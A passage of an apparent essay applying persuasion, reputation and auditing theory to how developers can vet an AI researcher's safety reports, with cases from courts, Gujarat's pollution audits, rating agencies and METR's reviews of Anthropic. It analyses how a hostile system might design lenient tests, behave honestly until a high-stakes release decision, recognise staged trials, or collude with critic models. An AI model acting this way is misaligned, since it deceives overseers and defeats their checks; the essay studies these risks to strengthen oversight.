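| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice if the judge must be 90% sure | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 96.7 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her and she has made no error of reasoning, but she is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor gains because she would have acquitted by default. Evidence of innocence therefore leaves him no worse off, and he can produce some of it to make the rest of his evidence just strong enough to convict.

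An AI researcher that chooses its own experiments could do the same. Suppose that 70% of methods like the new one are safe, and that the developers will adopt a method only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe. The test that gets the most methods adopted would pass every safe method and about 26% of the unsafe ones. The developers would then adopt about 78 of every 100 methods, including about eight unsafe ones. To build such a test, the system might pick conversations in which deceptive models usually behave well, and its report could describe each conversation accurately.

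Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how often the investigation incriminates the innocent. Developers who don't know how often a test passes unsafe methods could easily do worse than she does. They can estimate that rate, at least for familiar kinds of deception, by running the test on models they have trained to deceive.

The table's last row adds a judge who has committed to convicting only if she is 90% sure. The prosecutor then has to run a much better investigation, because a weak one would win him no convictions. Her commitment has to be binding, because she would want to convict if a case arrived with a 60% chance of guilt, and a prosecutor who expected her to give in would go back to weak investigations. The developers likewise need to fix the decisive tests and the pass mark before the system starts work, and to set the mark higher than they would otherwise accept. The system can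 propose further tests, but someone with no stake in the method should decide which ones count.

### Credibility built while little is at stake

When developers cannot check a report or its tests, they may fall back on the system's past reliability. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through behaviour. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to provide it until the time comes to exploit the trust it has earned.

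An enemy that expects to lose its influence after one lie should save the lie for a decision that matters. Suppose a hostile AI system would gain 1 by lying about a routine experiment and 1,000 by lying about whether its successor is safe to release. If there is even a 1% chance that the developers will later ask it about the release, keeping its credibility has an expected value of 10, which is more than it would gain from the routine lie. It will therefore behave exactly like a friendly system until it is asked about the release.

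Say the developers are 90% confident that the system is friendly, which is odds of 9 to 1, and it then reports truthfully on 100 low-stakes experiments. A friendly system would certainly do this, but so would a patient enemy, so the record should leave the developers' odds unchanged. The 3/*n* rule would put the system's rate of false reports below 3%. That may be right for routine experiments, but it gives no assurance about the release. If an enemy would instead lie in 2% of routine cases, it would have only a 13% chance of reporting truthfully on all 100, and the same record would raise the developers' confidence to 98.5%. How much they learn therefore depends on how impatient or careless they think an enemy would be, which they can't determine from a clean record.

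Being highly trusted doesn't keep a biased adviser honest either. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives an example of a biased adviser who cares ten times as much about the next decision as about the present one. She lies most of the time when her reputation is very bad or very good, because one more report will hardly change it. She tells the truth for the sake of her reputation mainly when it is somewhere in between.

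The listener still benefits from the enemy's strategy for a while, and Sobel's theory offers a justification for long-term arrangements that no contract enforces. A company that used a hostile system for 100 routine experiments would get 100 accurate results. It would be dangerous to treat those results as a reason to let the system make the release decision.

To learn about that decision, the developers would have to observe the system when it believes a lie would benefit it. They can stage the release decision repeatedly with copies that do not remember earlier trials, but the copies will tend either to all recognize a staged decision or to all miss it. If there is an even chance that they all recognize it, and an enemy that was fooled would certainly lie at least once, then 100 honest trials only double the odds that the system is not an enemy, to 18 to 1, or about 95% confidence. A thousand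 more trials of the same kind would not raise that confidence. The overseer must therefore ensure that the system cannot tell a routine or staged case from a decisive one. The newer Claude models' suspicion of tests suggests that this is getting harder.

### Honest advisers who shade their advice

Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of someone who wants exactly what the listener wants. Morris imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way of addressing racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on later questions. She may therefore recommend the policy, even if she only wants him to make good decisions. He then learns little from her recommendation, because she would have made it whatever she believed about the policy.

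In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the adviser has evidence that points to the right answer with some probability, say 75%. A good adviser shares the listener's aims, while a biased one always wants the listener to believe 1. The listener acts on the advice, finds out the truth, and revises his opinion of the adviser before asking her a second question.

Suppose he is 90% confident that the adviser is good, and expects a good adviser to report her evidence truthfully and a biased one to say 1 every time. If she says 0, he becomes certain that she is good. If she says 1 and is wrong, his confidence falls to 69%. It also falls, to 87%, if she says 1 and is right, because a biased adviser would have said the same. A good adviser whose evidence points to 1 must therefore choose between helping him now and being believed later.

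Morris proves that the listener learns nothing from the first answer if the later question matters enough. The more often good advisers say 0 to distinguish themselves from biased ones, the less the listener can infer from hearing it. Concern for reputation may also make biased advisers lie less and help the listener identify them, so it can still do good overall, depending on the model's parameters.

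The developers mostly suspect their AI researcher of being too reassuring, so "the method is safe" corresponds to 1 in Morris's model. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a warning from such an adviser was more precise than an all-clear. Morris's result weakens that conclusion for a system that expects to give advice again. A well-meaning system might warn against a sound method to preserve its credibility for a more important question, and the developers could then reject good methods or ignore warnings. Training could produce the same habit without any such plan if graders regularly marked down favourable conclusions for looking biased.

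Morris's problem depends on the adviser having evidence she cannot describe objectively, such as an overall impression. If she could prove afterwards what her evidence had been, the listener could judge her by whether she reported it accurately, and concern for her reputation would keep her honest. An AI researcher's overseers should therefore save everything the AI had seen when it gave its advice, and grade it on whether the advice followed from that evidence, not on how reassuring the conclusion was. This is hard when the conclusion rests on an overall impression, and much of a safety assessment may rest on one.

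### Advisers who want different things

The developers could also consult a second system. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended the cheap-talk model to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps her if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing biases, she doesn't learn everything if each expert speaks only once, but she may if they can rebut each other, which is one argument for the rounds of reply in AI debate.

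An example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a new model can safely have a degree of freedom of 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1, and one adviser wants the developers to choose 0.45 while another wants 0.35. Any agreed lie that pushed the decision above 0.40 would make the second adviser worse off, and any that pushed it below would make the first worse off, so there is no lie they would both want to tell. If both advisers wanted 0.45, each would be happy to confirm the other's exaggeration of how much freedom is safe.

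Differences between advisers other than opposition on a single scale can also help. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when the uncertainty has more than one dimension, two or more advisers can generally reveal everything, however much their interests conflict with the listener's. By contrast, with one adviser and one dimension, a bias of 0.25 was enough to stop all communication.

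The method is to ask each adviser only about matters on which it has no reason to mislead. Suppose developers want to know how safe a method is and how much computing power it needs. Their own system overstates safety but has no reason to misstate the computing power, so they should ask it only about that. A cloud-computing company's system exaggerates the computing power but has no reason to mislead them about safety, so they should ask it only about safety. Each system then controls only the part of the decision on which its interests match the developers', so the size of its bias on the other question does not matter.

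In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested this idea in the laboratory with two questions, each with two possible answers. They confirmed that a listener can get more information from two advisers than from one. The gain depended partly on whether an adviser's interests matched the listener's on one of the questions.

In practice the two questions may be linked. If safe methods tend to need more computing power, the cloud company gains from a verdict that only expensive methods are safe, so its system may be biased on both questions. The arrangement also fails if both advisers are biased in the same way across the two questions, because then there is no question that only one of them will answer honestly. And the developers have to know which way each system is biased before they can decide what to ask it.

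Adding advisers can leave a listener worse off when revealing evidence is costly, even if the advisers' interests conflict. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study biased advisers who can reveal or conceal evidence. When revealing it is costly, each adviser reveals less if there are others, because it expects their messages to supply some of the information. When concealing it is costly, each reveals more if there are others. A company that adds reviewers should therefore make it easy for them to report a problem and costly to hide one.

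Debate training rewards AI systems for opposing each other, but the systems may also care about other things. If two copies of a model both want their successor released, they share an aim on the question that matters most, and the critic might accept a lower score to achieve it. Systems with different aims could also collude if they met often enough to trade favours, each staying silent about the other's mistakes.

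Even a small chance that a critic shares the researcher's aim limits what extra critics can add. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and a critic that catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms stays silent, the chance of a flaw falls to 17%. It falls only to 22% if there is a 10% chance that the critic shares the researcher's aim and would stay silent about any flaw. More copies of the same critic would reduce that figure further, but never below 9%, because if one copy shared the researcher's aim, they all would, and none would report the flaw.

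To get below that limit, the overseer needs a critic whose interests on this particular question oppose the researcher's, and whose aims have a different origin. The researcher and critic must also have no way to make a deal, whether through messages, shared files or a convention that both learned in training. Separating their files is easier than meeting the other conditions. Systems from different companies are less likely to share a hidden aim than copies of one model, but developers who cannot measure a system's aims cannot be sure that two systems' aims differ.

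## How institutions vet advisers whose reasoning they cannot follow

Few people who need an expert arrange such tests themselves. A patient relies on a medical board to keep out impostors, and a juror relies on a judge to decide which witnesses may testify. Institutions can demand records, pay for second measurements and punish people who mislead them, which a lone novice cannot do. But someone in the institution still has to judge the expert, and that person is often another novice or an expert with their own interests.

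### Credentials and the regress of certifiers

Degrees and licences are based on the judgement of other experts. Goldman explains such judgements using Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists rate each other. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's views with their own opinions about the subject. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on third parties whom they have calibrated directly. Both methods start from the scientist's own opinions, which a novice doesn't have. The novice can only take the certifier's word, and so faces the same problem with the certifier as with the expert.

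Suppose half of all applicants to a profession are competent, and a good licensing board passes 95% of those and 20% of the rest. Someone licensed by this board has an 83% chance of being competent, up from 50% for applicants in general. If a novice thinks the board is equally likely to be a diploma mill that passes everyone, the licence should raise their estimate only to 62%. The novice could check whether an agency has accredited the board, but would then need a reason to trust the agency.

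A chain of certification can end in results that a novice can see. If flight examiners regularly passed incompetent pilots, planes would crash, and anyone can count crashes. But the certifiers can also vouch only for one another. A society of astrologers could set examinations, issue licences and accredit its own schools, and its paperwork would look much like medicine's. To tell the two kinds of chain apart, an outsider has to ask what visible failure would have exposed bad certification, and whether anyone was looking for it.

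Credentials transfer poorly to AI systems. An examination covers a small part of what a job demands, and examiners assume that a person who passes has picked up much of the rest through years of study and supervised practice. An AI system may pass without having any of it. A certificate for one version of a model would cover every copy, but the next version would need a new one. Vetting an AI system can also be directly circular. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its own models. Claude may well find mistakes there, but its approval can't certify the assessment, because the assessment is partly about whether to believe Claude.

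### What a judge can check

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem for a century, because judges with no scientific training have to decide which experts a jury may hear. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call an expert who had tested him for lying with a forerunner of the polygraph that measured blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1923. It ruled in *Frye v. United States* that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" for expert testimony based on it to be admitted.

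Under this test, a judge can rule on a technique without understanding it by finding out what the experts think of it. But the judge must decide who the experts are. Polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph, while many psychologists don't, so the choice of field can determine the outcome. The test also excludes sound new methods until the field accepts them.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts, though some states still use it. The families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their evidence because it was not generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges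 to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and offered four factors to consider.

| Factor | What a judge can find out without expertise | What takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether anyone has tested the theory | Whether the tests could have exposed a mistake |
| Peer review and publication | Whether a journal published the work | Whether its reviewers were any good |
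| Error rate, and standards for using the technique | What the reported error rate is | Whether it holds in the case at hand |
| General acceptance | How many experts accept the technique | Which field's experts should count |

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that he did not know what the majority meant by the "falsifiability" of a theory, and suspected that some other federal judges would not either. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) later surveyed 400 state judges. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or of error rates, while most understood peer review and general acceptance. Judges thus best understand the factors that depend on the judgment of other experts.

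Later rulings added questions that are easier for a judge to answer. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges excluded the families' experts again. They gave weight to whether the experts had formed their opinions in research they were already doing or in order to testify. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. A 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert evidence made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard.

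The developers could apply all of this to their AI system's report. They know the training method passed some tests, but they have an error rate for those tests only if someone has run them on models known to deceive. No outside expert has reviewed the method, and no field has accepted it. Under the rule in *Joiner*, the developers would strike out every conclusion that rests on the system's word alone, however good its record. That might remove the claim they most wanted to rely on. Because the burden of proof is on the report, the default would be not to use the method.

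In American trials, the two sides usually pick and pay the experts who testify. Federal judges may appoint their own experts but rarely do. This raises the question of what happens when the person being examined hires the examiner.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit to a yearly audit, and for years each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team visited randomly chosen plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings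 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

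Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone.

Credit rating agencies operated under something like Gujarat's old system before the 2008 financial crisis. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers whose bonds they rated. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them.

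Bribed judgement is only part of the explanation. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that grades can become inflated even if every agency is honest, because the issuer can ask several agencies and publish only the highest grade. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, the highest of their grades will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The harder a security is to assess, the larger the errors, and the more an issuer gains by shopping around.

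A company that picks the model that will review its AI researcher, writes the reviewer's instructions and decides whether to publish the result is in the same position as a bond issuer that chooses its own rating agency. It could try three reviewers in good faith, decide that the two harsh ones had misunderstood the task, and end up with the same kind of inflated rating.

Guerrero proposes a database of experts and random selection of experts as ways to make expert testimony more reliable when the interests of experts and novices diverge. A database could supply the records of success and integrity that novices lack. It works best for entries that novices can interpret without another expert, such as retracted papers, court findings and payments received. If someone has to judge whether an expert quoted an opponent fairly, novices must then decide whether to trust that person's judgment.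 Random selection would make it harder to shop for a favorable expert. If an issuer of securities had to accept the grade of one randomly chosen rating agency, it could not pick the agency with the highest grade, so honest errors would be as likely to be too low as too high.

Both ideas would need adapting for AI reviewers. A public database could list each model version's known incidents, if someone other than the model's developer maintained it. Choosing a reviewer at random from the available models is easy, and it keeps a company from picking the most lenient one. But few companies build models good enough to review alignment research, and those models tend to make the same mistakes, which random selection does nothing to prevent.

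### Five physicists and a proof by AI

A recent case shows how experts can vet an AI system's reasoning without following all of it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematically sound quantum theory in four dimensions. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists could read the proof at first. They included David Gross, a Nobel laureate, and Arthur Jaffe, who had set out the problem with Edward Witten in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

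OpenAI's models had written a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before, so the committee could leave the steps to the computer. In its second statement titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. That check takes a physicist, because a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe Yang–Mills theory.

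By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

The committee's handling of the material drew more criticism than its verdict. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes mathematicians' frustration at weeks of secrecy before the committee announced a partial release on 9 November. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, noted three days later that the committee had affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay as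 a way to release a proof with an account of what it establishes. But they conceded that a group shouldn't set the delay policy it applies, and they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

OpenAI picked the committee, as issuers pick their rating agencies. This was less worrying because the committee published findings that embarrassed the company, and because anyone who doubted the five physicists could run the checker and read the definitions once the Lean proof was public. The committee's authority mattered most in the weeks before that, when nobody else could check the work.

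The developers could ask their AI system to write its mathematical argument in Lean. Lean would reject any false step, so they would no longer need to follow each one. They would still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need. The physicists could compare OpenAI's definitions with standard ones, but alignment researchers have no standard mathematical definition of a deceptive model. A system could prove a theorem about some narrower property and label that property "honesty", and the developers would have to notice the difference. Even the right theorem would hold only under its assumptions, and experiments would have to show that a real model meets them.

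### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Most claims about AI safety come with no proof to check, and companies have begun asking outsiders to assess the evidence. The most active assessor is METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and reviews companies' safety claims. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

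In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic supports this rating by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that it would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

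The claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker claims. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make it "unlikely", and two arguments about training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from them together is legitimate to the extent that they are independent. The first two may not be, because a model that hid its aims well enough could have passed the tests and also looked like its well-behaved predecessors.

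In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished internal version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

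An AI system that cannot do much harm may be safe to use, but this gives nobody a reason to believe what it reports. METR's grounds for agreement will also weaken as systems improve. The developers want an AI researcher that can solve problems they cannot, and as a system approaches that level, its limits stop being a reason to think it is safe. The developers would then need to rely on evidence about its aims, which METR found inadequate.

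The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to cut passages or veto publication. It used neither right, and METR changed only some wording and details of method after hearing the company's comments. A year earlier, METR could question staff and see other internal material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

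Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November METR used wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

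Giving assessors wider access does not help readers much if readers cannot see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material. Readers cannot safely treat each redaction as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer would, because commercial secrecy could explain withholding good news as well as bad. They have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

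### Whether METR can check anything

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators embedded in AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would disqualify many of the people involved.

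The October terms address part of this problem, since Anthropic gave up its veto over the risk analysis. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor. The social ties are harder to remove, because most people who understand a company's training methods have worked at such companies or alongside people who do. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move from Anthropic to METR. He knows what to look for because he used to work at Anthropic, but that also means he may have to judge his friends.

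Even so, a checker with limited independence can help uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and reported three. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff discovered the missing set in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, and that it contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet reviewed anything, but staff found the gap because they had to assemble a complete record for METR.

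Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different worry, which applies even to a fully independent auditor. She argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training has taught it to do well on them.

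Auditors in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with an instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could repeat the reading within weeks and find out who had lied. Duflo and colleagues could therefore fix the system by changing incentives alone. If no instrument could have detected the pollutant, assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally would have produced only disinterested guesses. Evaluators of AI risk are closer to that situation. They are also a little like the rating agencies, whose models would have been wrong about house prices no matter who had paid for them. For now, independent evaluators may be most useful if they publish their evidence and reasoning unredacted, so that other researchers can challenge them.

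### Properties to demand of the AI itself

These arrangements mostly vet the company. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google, ask what to demand of the AI itself. They consider any AI system that pursues knowledge without constant human direction and changes what people believe. They leave open whether such a system has beliefs, but hold that it can give justified answers if it tracks the truth reliably.

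Marchal and colleagues argue that people should base trust in an AI system on three properties they can verify: it has demonstrated its competence, others can show its claims to be false if they are, and it behaves with intellectual virtue. They add that the system's goals should fit people's own aims in seeking knowledge. They also want technical records of where information comes from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. They fear that human review of AI work may otherwise become obsolete and that people will lose the skills it requires.

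Falsifiability is the most useful of the three properties for the developers, because a system can satisfy it through the way it writes its report. The system could state beforehand which result would refute its conclusion, and supply the code to test for it. Judges who struggle with falsifiability in general could still check whether the report contains such a statement. Intellectual virtue is much harder to verify. A system that admits its mistakes under observation may do so because its graders like admissions, and Mythos 5's answers about right and wrong predicted its behavior poorly. It is therefore too optimistic to call all three properties verifiable, at least for systems that can tell when someone is checking.

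### Penalties that an AI cannot suffer

Institutions keep human experts honest partly by threatening them with penalties. Suppose an auditor would gain 1 from a false report and lose 20, in fees and future work, if a back-check exposed it. The auditor does better to tell the truth as long as the chance of exposure is above 5%. An AI system has no fees or career to lose, so that loss has no obvious counterpart. But each of the usual penalties also has functions other than deterrence, and some of those still apply to AI systems.

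Revoking a doctor's licence keeps that doctor away from patients and deters others. Developers can similarly withdraw a model from research, and they can do so more thoroughly, because one proven fabrication is a reason to withdraw every copy, whereas a medical board suspends only the doctor who committed the fraud. But a company may have come to depend on the model for most of its work, and it will then be as reluctant to withdraw it as a town would be to lose its only doctor.

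Paying auditors from a central fund in Gujarat changed whom they needed to please. An AI reviewer's nearest equivalent to an employer is whoever trains it, grades its work and decides which version to keep. An outside body could do this for the models that review safety research, using reports with flaws it had planted. The company under review would neither choose the reviewer nor know which flaws to expect. This seems the most promising part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because it does not depend on the reviewer caring about money. But the outside body would need the computing power and skill to train, or at least select, a good reviewer, and METR's critics already doubt that METR has enough people to read what Anthropic gives it.

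Back-checks can still measure how often an adviser's reports are false, whether or not the adviser fears them. If an AI system reports on 2,000 experiments and 5% of the reports are false, rerunning 100 at random has a 99.5% chance of uncovering at least one false report. If only one report is false but the whole conclusion depends on it, the chance of picking it is 5%. Developers should therefore always rerun the experiments that carry the most weight and use random checks for the rest. They could also use training to penalise the falsehoods they find, but the system might learn which reports people tend to check. Auditors who are honest only out of fear are good enough for a regulator that can keep measuring chimneys indefinitely, but developers need honesty on questions where they have nothing to measure.

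The people around the system can still face legal penalties or lose their reputations. Since 2002 the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar law could require a named person at an AI company to certify its safety evidence, listing the checks that people carried out and the results they withheld. The signatory would have strong reasons to get those facts right. But the threat of prison cannot help anyone find out whether an AI researcher's uncheckable conclusion is true. A cautious signatory would refuse to vouch for it, and if the law required a signature anyway, the signature would mean little. Penalties can also come too late to protect anyone. The rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's settled over their mortgage ratings only in 2015 and 2017, for about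 $1.4 billion and $864 million.

Human employees provide another safeguard, which companies may lose without noticing. A researcher who thinks a safety report is misleading can resign and say so publicly, as Benton did over the risks he believes the industry is taking. Outsiders pay attention partly because the person gives up a salary and colleagues by leaving. An AI system that objected to a report in writing would give up nothing, and the company would decide whether anyone outside read the objection. Developers could send such objections, along with the system's logs, to an outside evaluator before anyone at the company could edit them. Companies will need this kind of channel more as they hand more research over to AI, because fewer people will be close enough to the work to know that something is wrong.

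## Recognising expertise where success has no agreed test

Gujarat's regulator could catch a dishonest auditor because a second team could measure the same chimney. Some fields have no such check. Someone who knows nothing about engineering can see whether a bridge stands, but someone with no ear for music has no similar way to tell a good music critic from a bad one. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it isn't linked to another field where they do. Few people can follow theoretical physics, but it isn't an island because engineers use it to build things that visibly work. Nguyen thinks that moral and aesthetic judgement may be islands.

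Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even where success has no agreed test. Some philosophers have concluded that it can't, since only people who don't need the advice can recognise it. But most people who look for advice have some ability of their own, and can use it to find someone a little better. The same method can also make their judgement worse. Someone with slightly bad judgement will tend to choose an adviser who shares its faults, learn from that adviser, and then choose the next one with even worse judgement. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without any deception.

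A simple model shows how much a seeker's eventual judgement can depend on her initial judgement. Suppose she repeatedly chooses between a better and a worse adviser, and at first has a 60% chance of picking the better one. Each time she picks the better adviser, that chance rises by ten percentage points, and each time she picks the worse one, it falls by ten. She is therefore more likely to improve than to decline while the chance is above 50%, and more likely to decline while it is below. Eventually she always picks the better adviser or always picks the worse one. Starting from 60%, she has a 75% chance of ending up always picking the better one. Starting from 70% she has a 91% chance, and from 40% only 25%. She can't easily tell which outcome she has reached, because she is satisfied with her advisers in both cases.

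An AI company could drift in the same way. If it relies on its current model to judge which version of the next one is the better researcher, a slight bias toward reports that merely sound thoughtful could grow with each generation.

### Practice with feedback

On an island, even experts may not know whether they have any skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009) considered when to believe an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had started from opposite views. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army with great confidence and almost no success. They agreed on two conditions:

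- The environment must be regular enough for the cues an expert can observe to predict what will happen.
- The expert must have had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Poker involves luck but meets the first condition, because good play reliably improves a player's chances. Long-range political forecasting does not meet it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people who have learned a false pattern can feel just as sure as those who have learned a real one. A professional may also be skilled at some parts of a job but not others, without knowing which.

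Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval carries a similar risk. The system gets more practice than any human researcher, with immediate feedback, but whenever reviewers approve a convincing mistake, the system becomes more likely to repeat it.

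The best-known study of experts who fail these conditions is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and clearly worse than simple statistical rules. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists were barely more accurate on their own subject than well-read people from other fields.

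These experts eventually got feedback, but many explained it away by saying they had been almost right, or right about everything except the timing. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who fitted everything into one big theory, and the most famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Most of the questions had answers within a year, and the organisers scored every forecast. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of forecasters who reached the top 2% in one year stayed there the next, which luck could not explain. Some people therefore had forecasting skill, but nobody could have identified them without scoring their forecasts. The developers could test their AI researcher in the same way, by asking it to predict the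 results of experiments they are about to run. They would learn whether it understands current models, but not whether its opinion of a system that does not exist yet is reliable.

### Scoring experts by their consistency

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a way to score experts without knowing any right answers. In *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), they argue that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must judge the same case the same way twice. Their index divides the first ability by the lack of the second:

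index = (variation between judgements of different cases) / (variation between repeated judgements of the same case).

Suppose a reviewer scores four safety reports at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a month later, without recognising them, at 30, 50, 70 and 90. Weiss and Shanteau's formula gives a variance of 1,333 between reports and 50 between repeated scores of the same report. The index is the ratio of the two, about 27. A reviewer who gave scores at random would get an index of around 1 over many reports.

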